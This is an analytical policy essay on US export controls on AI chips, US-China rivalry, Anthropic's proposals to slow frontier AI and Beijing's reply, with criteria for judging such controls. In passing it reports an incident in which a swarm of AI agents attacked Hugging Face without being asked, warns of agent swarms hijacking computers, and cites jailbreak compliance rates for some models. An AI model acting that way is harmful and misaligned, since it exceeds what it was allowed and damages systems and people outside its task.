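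Cai Cuihong's view is closer to AI Now's, since both describe American companies and the American state strengthening each other. AI Now's account is more careful because it notes that the interests of the companies and the state conflict over chip exports. AI Now also describes governments in Europe and the Gulf spending heavily to build national AI industries, and its worry about companies becoming too strategically important to fail would apply equally to Huawei.

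The disagreement affects which remedies each side could accept. If the United States, China and the European Union each controlled their own chip supply, Beijing would have much less to complain about, but people in all three places would still live under a government that could decide who builds AI. An international chip authority might satisfy Kumar's demand that affected states have a say, but a critic of concentrated power would see it as moving control even further from the people who use AI.

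## Does an American lead in AI make the world safer, as defenders argue?

Defenders of the controls can accept that power over chips is dangerous in anyone's hands and still want the United States to have more of it than China for the next few years. They mainly argue that powerful AI could upset the military balance or escape human control, that a country well ahead can slow down to deal with those dangers without being overtaken, and that chips are the input a government can best restrict to keep a rival behind. If all three claims are true, an American lead also benefits people in Jakarta and Nairobi, even if no one consulted them.

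### The dangers

Amodei made the military case in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought that if China also got millions of chips, it could put more talent and money than the United States into military uses and might "take a commanding lead on the global stage". If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. In a footnote, he wrote that the goal is to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should be able to share in the benefits of AI for science and medicine.

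Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reports that the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had it first. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, titled *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Anthropic's head of national security policy argues that Chinese cloud companies already serve the security agencies and will obviously supply them with AI. This is decent evidence that China will use AI militarily, but much weaker evidence that a lead of some months would bring dominance. It also gives a country that fears Washington no reason to feel safer if the Americans are ahead.

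The January 2025 essay doesn't discuss the separate danger of losing control of AI. Anthropic's later paper argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures mostly concern misuse, and a model that refuses criminal requests may still act against its developer's wishes.

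The incident that most alarmed Amodei happened at an American company. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) admits that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. An American lead therefore reduces this danger only if Americans use it to be more careful.

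### Does being ahead make companies careful?

Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but the companies are also racing one another. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. The attack on Hugging Face happened while both were months ahead of China. A lead over China removes one excuse for haste but leaves the commercial reasons in place, so defenders also need a way to make American companies slow down together. Amodei now proposes this, though he says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help.

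### Chips and the size of the lead

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former American official Chris McGuire says that what counts is total computing power, meaning the quality of the chips multiplied by their number. By that measure the United States is far ahead. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts total American computing power at about 16 times China's. Smuggling can't easily close a gap of that size. Amodei argued in 2025 that people can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade, but not ten or a hundred billion.

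The lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times the compute should give a lead of one to two years. Imitation probably explains most of the difference between that estimate and the actual lead. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, rent American chips in foreign data centres, and learn which techniques work by watching others try them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without imitation, which is within Astral Codex Ten's range.

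So chip controls seem to work, but less well than one would expect from the ratio of chips. In January 2025 Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models that were seven to ten months old. If the two estimates are comparable, which is doubtful, nearly two more years of controls have not lengthened the lead, though they may have kept it from disappearing.

### How much time does a lead buy?

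Suppose the leading country is L months ahead, counted in months of progress at its own recent pace. It then pauses for P months while its rival keeps advancing at a fraction r of that pace. The rival gains rP months, so the lead shrinks to L − rP and is gone once the pause reaches L/r months.

Six and a half months is a reasonable current value for L. It is the gap between the two countries' models on tests, so it doesn't directly measure military use or unreleased models. It is also uncertain, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The table compares this lead with one of 18 months, the midpoint of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by 2028. A negative number means that China is ahead when the pause ends.

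| Rival's pace (r) | 6.5-month lead, 6-month pause | 6.5-month lead, 12-month pause | 18-month lead, 6-month pause | 18-month lead, 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −5.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 1.25 | −1 | −8.5 | 10.5 | 3 |

In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two". But the American lead is now six and a half months, so if American labs paused for a year and China didn't slow down, China would end up almost half a year ahead. For the United States to stay in front, China's pace would have to fall below 54% of the earlier American pace during a one-year pause, or below 27% during a two-year pause. If American labs worked at half speed instead and China didn't slow down, the lead would last 13 months, but their progress would be delayed by only six and a half months, the same delay as pausing until the lead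 was gone. This arithmetic is the best argument for a larger lead, and therefore for tighter controls.

Values of r above 1 are possible because copying is easier than inventing. When a pause begins, the rival still has half a year of proven results to catch up on and can skip the experiments that failed. At 1.25 times the old American pace, it would close a lead of six and a half months in a little over five. After that, imitation couldn't help it because there would be nothing left to copy. If its pace then dropped to 0.5, it would finish a one-year pause 3.4 months ahead, rather than the 8.5 in the table.

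ChinaTalk goes further, arguing that a slower leader also slows its followers. If American labs held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China. This supports a slowdown but weakens the case that the United States must first deny China chips, since a modest lead would be enough. However, nobody has tried such a slowdown, and the estimate depends on Chinese labs struggling without anyone to follow.

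The formula also assumes that the United States would let its lead fall to zero, which no American government is likely to do. If officials insist on staying M months ahead, the time available is only (L − M)/r. With a lead of six and a half months and a minimum of six, that is two weeks at equal pace. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she inferred that they thought "the larger, the better". If the minimum rises with the lead, a larger lead provides no more time. Defenders who want the lead for safety should be able to say how large it must be before the United States would let it shrink.

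### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The argument received its most public test in September 2026. On 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Amodei published his essay four days later.

He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. And the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he now thought researchers could make good use of the extra time.

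He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees, as banking supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Companies would still train models, but they would spend more time making them safe.

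The essay also called for holding China back. Qian quotes Amodei as writing that a slowdown in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have", and that keeping this lead "as large as possible" was a key part of it. Amodei therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds that he wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists protection against the theft of models and measures against unauthorised distillation. Yet Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

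Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto. President Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

### Beijing's reply

The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, answered the next day. Its editorial, quoted in the Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic*, said that the essay looked like a rational statement about safety but was a "Cold War playbook". The editorial said the essay's real aim was to curb China's AI through technological barriers and to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". It added that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Alberto attributes the "playbook" phrase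 to Xi Jinping, which makes a newspaper's polemic sound like national policy.

Chinese officials followed on 14 September. Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman who had attacked the Diffusion Rule, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Commerce Ministry, according to Stan, called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Chen Yixin, a top security official, had already published his own essay, which accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantage to hinder innovation elsewhere and warned of what hostile forces could do with the technology.

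Stan summarises more specific points from three researchers interviewed by the Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with China's open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics and AI research at a Shenzhen institute, argued that describing AI as decisive for national security and the future of civilisation turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure". The AI Now Institute makes nearly the same complaint from the American left.

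Neither ministry had mentioned AI safety when it attacked American chip policy in January 2025, but now a state newspaper was saying outright that safety was a cover for containment. The evidence for this was still thin. As Stan remarks, the Commerce Ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy, and Trump rejected the slowdown the same day. But in rejecting it, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". That statement would have been much better evidence of a wish for dominance than the blog post was, though Trump was dismissing the safety argument when he made it.

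In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) kept both demands, restating the third step as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the incident hotline that Washington and Beijing had since agreed to set up, and he proposed American laws, including limits on how far AI may speed up its own development. He also repeated that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

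### Is it inconsistent to ask for both?

Shultz (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei denies wanting an AI Cold War while agitating for one. Xiang makes a similar but more precise complaint.

The two requests are logically consistent. A country can propose a joint slowdown while preparing for a refusal, and chip controls would limit how far China could get ahead if it refused or cheated. A critic needs to show that the preparation makes refusal more likely, and the formula shows one way it could. If both sides stop at once, r is zero and the lead stays at L for as long as the pause lasts. The United States would be asking China to accept, for the sake of safety, a gap that the United States had worked to make as large as possible. Even a Chinese official who fully believed in the danger would have reason to bargain over that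 gap before agreeing to stop.

The reasons for the controls have also changed, while the recommendation has stayed the same. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei did not mention slowing down. He hoped that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", which would mean keeping the lead rather than giving it up to slow down. By September 2026, the lead was supposed to give Americans room to slow down. Amodei explains why he changed his mind about a slowdown, and an old policy can have new reasons. But the two purposes would require different policies, at least once the lead was large enough to use.

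Anthropic's *2028* also calls for more than the safety argument supports. It says the United States should lead in the adoption and global distribution of AI as well as in the ability of its models. In its favourable scenario, Chinese AI companies have no customers outside a small group of autocracies. A lead in ability might allow more time for safety work. Keeping Huawei's data centres out of poorer countries could reduce Beijing's influence there, but it wouldn't allow more time for that work. These wider aims are hard to reconcile with the 2025 essay's footnote, which limited the goal to preventing military dominance. The 2025 essay also doesn't describe how people in China would receive the medical and scientific benefits it promises them.

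Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown might preserve its position. He is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't want the industry to police itself. The commercial motive for holding back China in particular is weaker than Xiao implies, because China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Cheap Chinese models could still force American prices down. Zvi, who fears AI more than Amodei does, sees little safety benefit in an Anthropic lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that the company is racing to superintelligence to set an example on safety, and that the example is "woefully inadequate".

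### The security dilemma

The disagreement between Amodei and Beijing looks very much like a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Amodei for ignoring this problem and argues that by stressing hostility to China he makes the conflict he fears more likely.

An American can read Amodei's January 2025 essay as a plan to keep a repressive government from dominating the world. But a Chinese general would notice that Amodei hopes withholding chips will give the United States and its allies a "commanding and long-lasting lead", and that he expects AI powerful enough to provide that lead within two years. The essay's footnotes about medicine would not reassure the general, who would probably want to build chips faster and steal more models. Chen warns about hostile forces much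 as Anthropic warns about the Communist Party.

It is harder to show that the controls caused much of this behaviour. Anthropic points out that Beijing started its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the October 2022 controls. China was also modernising its armed forces with AI anyway. If it would have raced at nearly full speed regardless, the controls slowed it while adding little hostility. The dilemma is more convincing as a warning about the next steps. A six-month lead probably frightens a rival less than a two-year lead that seems to be growing. The larger lead that defenders want could therefore allow more time for safety work, but also give China more reason to act rashly before it falls too far behind. The formula leaves this out because it treats r as independent of L.

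### Do the controls block cooperation on safety?

Triolo's claim that the controls have blocked cooperation on safety is too broad. The two governments agreed on their hotline while the controls were in force, and Chinese officials kept asking for joint governance even as they denounced Amodei.

Anthropic claims the opposite, that engagement works best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", because Beijing then has more reason to accept American terms. Anthropic offers little evidence for this. The hotline came when the American lead was about half a year, much less than the one to two years Anthropic hopes for, so it supports neither side.

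How chip controls affect cooperation between the United States and China probably depends on the kind of cooperation. A hotline or an exchange of test results requires little, and both sides gain from it even if they distrust each other. A joint slowdown would require inspectors, and it would freeze the American lead. China would have to trust that the United States would not exploit its larger stock of chips when the agreement ended. The controls could easily matter here, both as a source of distrust and as something Beijing would want removed. By promising to keep them whatever happens, Amodei gives up the most valuable thing Washington could offer in return. A defender might prefer to treat the controls as negotiable, which would please Triolo, but Chinese labs would then get the compute before anyone knew whether they would keep the agreement.

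### The dependence on short timelines

A lead in chips is useful for safety only if the dangerous systems arrive while it lasts. Chhabra makes this point when he describes the task as keeping the advantage until China can make the technology itself. Amodei expected AI beyond almost all human ability in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's paper forecasts transformative systems by 2028. If they are right, denying China chips for a few years could cover the whole period that matters, and Chinese factories would still be far from catching up.

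If they are wrong, the controls' harms come before any benefit. The controls encourage Chinese firms to replace American chips, irritate countries that want to buy from both sides, and use up goodwill that a later agreement would need. Anthropic replies that there is little sign of China's chip industry catching up, and the figures for Huawei support this for now. But Astral Codex Ten reports that China itself expects to catch up in about ten years. Someone who thinks powerful AI is 15 years away should therefore expect the lead to be gone by the time it could be used for safety, and should worry more about the controls' effect on relations between the two governments in the meantime.

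## How can a safety-motivated chip control be told from one meant to preserve dominance?

The design of a chip control is better evidence of whether it serves safety or dominance than its supporters' motives are, because it is usually easier to find out what a control does, and to whom, than why its supporters wanted it. For example, Amodei's reasons for chip controls changed between 2025 and 2026, but an officer applying the controls would have refused the same sales in both years.

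### Why motive is a poor test

Supporters of export controls often want different things. In Winter-Levy's account, those who hoped to trade chips for concessions included both promoters of international AI safety standards and diplomats seeking influence over undecided states. Both groups could have backed the same deal. Triolo finds three goals in the Commerce Department's documents: denying adversaries military and surveillance technology, preserving American advantages, and steering the world towards supply chains that Washington trusts. Rules also stay in force after the officials who wrote them leave office. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, questioned Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead while most of the rules written to secure it were still in force.

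Congress wrote mixed motives into export-control law. The *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code tells officials to restrict exports "only to the extent necessary" to protect national security, further foreign policy or meet international obligations. It also lists preserving America's military superiority and strengthening its defence industry as purposes, and declares that national security requires American leadership in technology. Officials may use the power only to further all these objectives, so they can't lawfully act for safety alone. The passage on leadership is mainly a warning against controls that would make American companies less competitive, so it is less damning than it sounds.

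Even a complete record of officials' thoughts might not help, because someone like Sullivan, who saw American leadership as a security goal in itself, has no second motive to hide. Someone with a selfish motive can also have a good reason. Nuclear states benefit from keeping other countries from building nuclear weapons, but more nuclear states may still mean more chances of war. Governments can also support the same control for different reasons. Hmaidi and Chang observe in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress* that America's Western allies also want to limit China's military build-up, but that few accept Washington's claim to AI hegemony.

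Trade judges have faced the same problem. Japan taxed shochu, a spirit made almost entirely in Japan, less heavily than whisky, vodka and other spirits. In 1996 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that judges could usually detect protectionism from "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of a measure, and did not need to work out why legislators had adopted it. It said a large enough difference in tax could itself be evidence.

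The analogy is limited because Japan broke the rule once the judges found that its tax protected domestic producers, whereas a chip control that happens to protect American companies might still be worth having if it prevented a catastrophe. Motives also help predict how officials will use their discretion and whether they will lift a control once the danger has passed.

Six criteria can do for chip controls roughly what the Appellate Body did for taxes: fit, symmetry, access, civilian use, outside review and price. Fit, civilian use and outside review come fairly directly from export-control and trade law, while the other three have only partial precedents there. The set is a new synthesis that no court or statute uses in full, and a government could fake meeting any of the criteria.

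### Fit with a named hazard

Officials who restrict chips for safety should be able to name the danger, and the restriction should be tighter where the danger is greater. The "only to the extent necessary" rule already sets a similar standard, and Congress used the same words in *Public Law 96-72* (1979). Current law also requires officials to concentrate on items that could pose a serious threat and to limit unilateral controls on goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere.

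The WTO panel that ruled on Russia's transit restrictions in 2019 held that a government may not escape its trade obligations by relabelling commercial interests as security interests (much of the ruling is reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025). The panel also held that the further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the government must explain what it is protecting, and that the measure must be at least a plausible way to protect it. A contest over which country will lead in AI is a long way from armed conflict, so on this reasoning Washington would owe a fairly precise explanation.

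Triolo gives an example of poor fit. American officials put the Chinese memory chip maker YMTC on the Entity List partly because it might supply Huawei, which was already on the list. The memory would have gone into products such as smartphones, and nobody had identified those phones as a threat.

The easiest way to make a control appear to fit its stated hazard is to name a hazard so broad that it covers everything. "Military-civil fusion", for example, can make any Chinese buyer a possible military user. The WTO panel's standard was also low enough for Russia to meet. Russia had banned some Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory, and one ban covered whatever goods were subject to import duty, which is a poor indicator of danger. Russia described the emergency partly as a "hypothetical question", and the panel still accepted its defence. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating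 the political from the economic*, later tried to distinguish the security interests behind the restrictions from the economic considerations.

A control can also fit its stated safety purpose poorly without being meant to preserve dominance. Officials may choose a crude threshold because companies would quickly design around a finer one, or because they are in a hurry.

### Symmetry

A training run that might escape human control is as dangerous in Texas as in Shenzhen, so a government that restricts other countries' compute to prevent accidents should accept tests, inspections or limits for its own laboratories. One-sided limits give less reason to doubt a military justification, because fear of a rival's army doesn't give a government reason to restrict itself. But American officials who cite both accidents and military use should at least regulate American companies to prevent accidents.

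Trade law has a version of this test for natural resources. A government may restrict exports to conserve a resource only if it also restricts production or consumption at home. China used this exception to defend its export quotas on rare earths, but in 2014 it lost a case brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan. The WTO panel concluded that the quotas served industrial policy rather than conservation. China could now ask whether the United States also restricts chips at home, though the United States would answer that it relies on the security exception, which has no such condition.

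A leading country can make chip controls look symmetrical by accepting a limit it never planned to reach or by proposing an equal freeze once it is far ahead.

### Access and civilian use

If a chip control is meant to prevent leaks or misuse, a buyer who removes those risks should be able to get the chips. The government imposing the control would have to publish its standards and license any buyer who meets them, without demanding other favours. The closest precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), which open membership "on a global and non-discriminatory basis" to states that meet agreed criteria. But those criteria only cover joining the group, and each member still decides for itself which exports to allow.

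Officials can write standards that hardly any buyer could meet, or that measure loyalty. Requiring a data centre to keep out thieves protects the chips, but requiring its government to vote with Washington at the United Nations only tests loyalty. A demand that the buyer adopt American controls on China could serve either purpose, since it would close a route for leaks and recruit an ally. Refusing a particular buyer doesn't prove bad faith, because there may be no reliable way to check that its army won't use the chips.

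The effects on ordinary civilian users should be considered separately because AI chips are useful for almost everything. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement promised that it would not "impede bona fide civil transactions". Triolo thinks the American controls fail this standard. China plans to put AI into 90% of its economy by 2030, and he argues that keeping its companies at a fixed level of hardware looks designed mostly to slow economic growth.

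An exemption for hospitals and universities would be good evidence of a narrower purpose, but officials could make it useless by covering only obsolete chips or taking two years to process each licence. The absence of an exemption is harder to interpret, because a government concerned only with safety might also refuse one. A weapons laboratory could use a hospital's processors at night, and nobody has an easy way to detect this.

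### Outside review

The government imposing the control holds most of the facts needed to apply the other criteria, so someone who doesn't benefit from the control should be able to check those facts. The WTO's security exception lets governments withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests, but the 2019 panel ruled that governments are not the sole judges of when the exception applies.

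China and the United States took unexpected sides in that case, given their present dispute. Washington argued that no panel could judge Russia's claim. Beijing accepted the panel's jurisdiction but urged extreme caution, and said that governments should invoke the exception in good faith. The American drafters of the exception had been more worried about abuse, and in 1947 their delegate warned that, with too broad an exception, countries would act "under the guise of security" for commercial ends.

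A government can fake review by choosing friendly reviewers or by letting them check only that officials followed the procedure. It may also have honest reasons for secrecy, since publishing how it caught one smuggler would help the next avoid detection. Review can come too late to matter. Ukraine began its WTO complaint against Russia in September 2016, and the panel reported in April 2019. In a similar time, a restricted AI chip could go from the best available to second-rate.

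### Price

If chips are too dangerous to sell to a particular buyer, getting investment, tariff cuts or diplomatic support in return does not make the sale safer. A government that lifts a restriction in exchange for such concessions therefore shows that it was treating the restriction at least partly as a bargaining tool. The draft American rule of March 2026 demanded matching investment, which would have been evidence that it was partly a bargaining tool. The nearest legal precedent for this test is a narrow rule in American export law against charging fees for licences.

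Some concessions from buyers, such as letting inspectors in or paying for better data centre security, do make a chip sale safer. The safety advocates in Winter-Levy's account who wanted to trade chips for better safety standards would pass this test, while the diplomats who wanted influence would not. Officials can also trade away a control that their predecessors sincerely meant for safety, and the trade is then evidence only about the officials who made it.

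Price and symmetry are probably the most informative of the six criteria, because a government can meet them only by refusing something it wants or by limiting its own companies. Publishing a standard or promising to protect civilians is much easier. Two older regimes show how the criteria work when the controls are real.

### CoCom

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to carry out their embargo against the communist countries. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, American policy shifted in the 1960s towards controlling goods that could add to another country's military potential. An advocate of strict controls at the Heritage Foundation described CoCom's standard at the end of the Cold War as "strategic significance", which covered technologies that would make an adversary's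 forces more effective, such as supercomputers and advanced sensors.

CoCom thus did fairly well on fit, at least in its later decades. It had no symmetry, since its members built the same supercomputers for their own armies. The Soviet Union could not qualify for access by meeting a standard, although members could request exceptions. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter on the committee, lists the exceptions CoCom approved, including some for computers. Only allies reviewed its decisions.

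Western governments set up a parallel committee, ChinCom, to embargo China after it entered the Korean War. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes this embargo as punitive and much stricter, even though the People's Republic was not yet a technological competitor. Its severity depended more on China's conduct in Korea than on the military value of the goods.

CoCom ended on 31 March 1994, but its members kept using its lists as the basis for their national controls while they negotiated a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995, and all became founding members. This suggests that the lists described militarily useful goods and that the choice of whom to deny them was political. The former targets were admitted mainly because they were no longer adversaries.

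CoCom's members openly wanted to keep technology from a rival bloc, so its low marks don't show that it was a pretext. The criteria can identify a control aimed at an adversary, but they can't determine whether the adversary was dangerous enough to justify it. Someone who feared a Soviet invasion of West Germany would have approved of CoCom despite its marks.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 looks much better. It separates the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) from all others, which promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

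| Criterion | CoCom | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Fairly good for the Soviet bloc, poor for China | Good |
| Symmetry | None | A promise to disarm, without a deadline |
| Access | Exceptions case by case | Peaceful technology for states that accept inspection |
| Civilian use | Partly protected | Protected |
| Outside review | By allies only | Inspectors check the states without weapons |
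| Price | No general offer to sell exemptions | Mostly firm, with a major exception for India in 2008 |

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Singh (1998), an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He asked why nuclear weapons should make the world safer when five states hold them but more dangerous when India does, and argued that if deterrence worked in the West, it should work in India too. He called the different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" and demanded either disarmament or equal security for everyone, neither of which better access to reactors would have provided.

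Singh was angriest about the 1995 decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The treaty had originally run for 25 years, and he argued that the extension made a temporary inequality permanent. He also objected to a clause in the 1996 test-ban treaty that required ratification by India and 43 other countries before it could enter into force. He said that China had insisted on the clause while supplying nuclear technology to Pakistan. If Singh is right, China, a recognized nuclear-weapon state, was willing to press rules on a country without that status.

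Supporters of extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a serious argument. Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute the extension partly to the belief that more nuclear-armed states would be bad for international security. Graham had led the American effort to secure the extension. Pakistan tested its own weapons about two weeks after India did, which Singh himself called predictable. The treaty was meant to prevent this kind of spread from one country to another.

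Singh's motives were also open to question. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests partly to a "widespread public thirst for international recognition". A critic in Himal Southasian mocked the idea of an "anti-imperialist" bomb and argued that the nuclear threat to India had actually decreased. Singh denied that domestic politics had driven the decision. He wrote that one simple, low-yield device would have pleased voters, but India had tested a range of technologies needed for a credible deterrent. None of this affects his main observation that the treaty ranks states.

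In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, exempted India from its usual ban on nuclear trade with states that don't accept full inspection. India agreed to inspections of its civilian reactors and kept its moratorium on nuclear testing, both of which reduced the danger. But the United States had pushed for the exemption partly because it wanted India as a strategic partner. The price criterion can't separate the safety reason from the strategic one.

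### A control can pass and still entrench dominance

Suppose Washington allowed any company in the world to build a very large AI data centre if it passed a published security test. The test would apply equally to American firms, would not affect hospitals or universities, and would be open to inspection by an international panel. Nobody could pay to avoid it. This control would pass all six criteria. Yet five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and they would pass easily because they have the engineers and the money. A new company in Indonesia would have to spend much of its budget on security before it trained any models. The rule would be sincerely meant and useful, but it would probably widen the American lead.

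The criteria are more useful for detecting pretexts than for judging who ends up able to build frontier AI. The Appellate Body's method would help more with the second question, since it compares the burden on each side whatever the legislators intended, but it can't weigh that burden against the danger avoided. American companies would also strongly influence what the security test contained, which is the structural power that Strange described.

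A control that fails one of these criteria can still be worth having. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fails on symmetry, but abolishing it would probably leave India's neighbours less safe. Critics can instead ask the controlling state to repair the failure, for example by helping poorer countries pay for security or by setting an end date. The treaty's original 25-year term at least forced the nuclear powers to make their case again in 1995. An American chip control that expired every few years would give the Indonesian and Brazilian governments a similar chance to demand a justification, but only if the United States needed their agreement to renew it.

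## Did the AI Diffusion Rule sort countries by risk or by alliance?

The AI Diffusion Rule is a good test case for criteria such as fit, access and price because it set terms for chip sales to almost every country. BIS published it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal three days before that deadline, so nobody knows how officials would have used their discretion. But the regulation is long and precise, so we can infer fairly well which differences between countries mattered to the people who wrote it.

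### How the rule worked

Until then, American companies had needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. From 2023 they also needed one for some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. The new rule required a licence for every destination, with exceptions, according to the operative text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Commentators described the result as three tiers of countries.

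The top tier was the United States and eighteen other destinations: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Buyers there could import as many chips as they liked after certifying that they would not pass them on without permission. The bottom tier was the embargoed countries and Macau, where officials would normally refuse a licence, as before. All other countries were in the middle tier. The rules depended on a company's home country as well as the data centre's location, so an Indian company's data centre in Germany did not get Germany's exemption, and a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia fell under the rules for China.

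BIS measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The table converts the middle tier's limits into chips using figures from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Those figures work out to about 15,800 TPP per chip, the performance of an Nvidia H100.

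| Way to import chips | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per company per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences after an agreement with Washington | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 |
| Trusted national operator | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company and country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
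| Trusted American or top-tier operator | 7% of the company's AI computing power per country | Depends on the company |

Small orders needed no licence and didn't count towards the national cap. The White House said that most orders were of this size, especially those from universities and hospitals, so the rule did little to hinder civilian use. But the exemption was also a loophole, because thirty shell companies that hid their common owner could each have imported 1,700 chips in a year. Together that is 51,000 chips, more than the national cap for three years. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the threshold was higher than research and small businesses needed and suggests about 300 chips instead.

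For larger orders, officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. A government could as much as double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. These agreements would align a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with those of the United States, according to the White House, though clean energy has no obvious bearing on whether chips leak to China.

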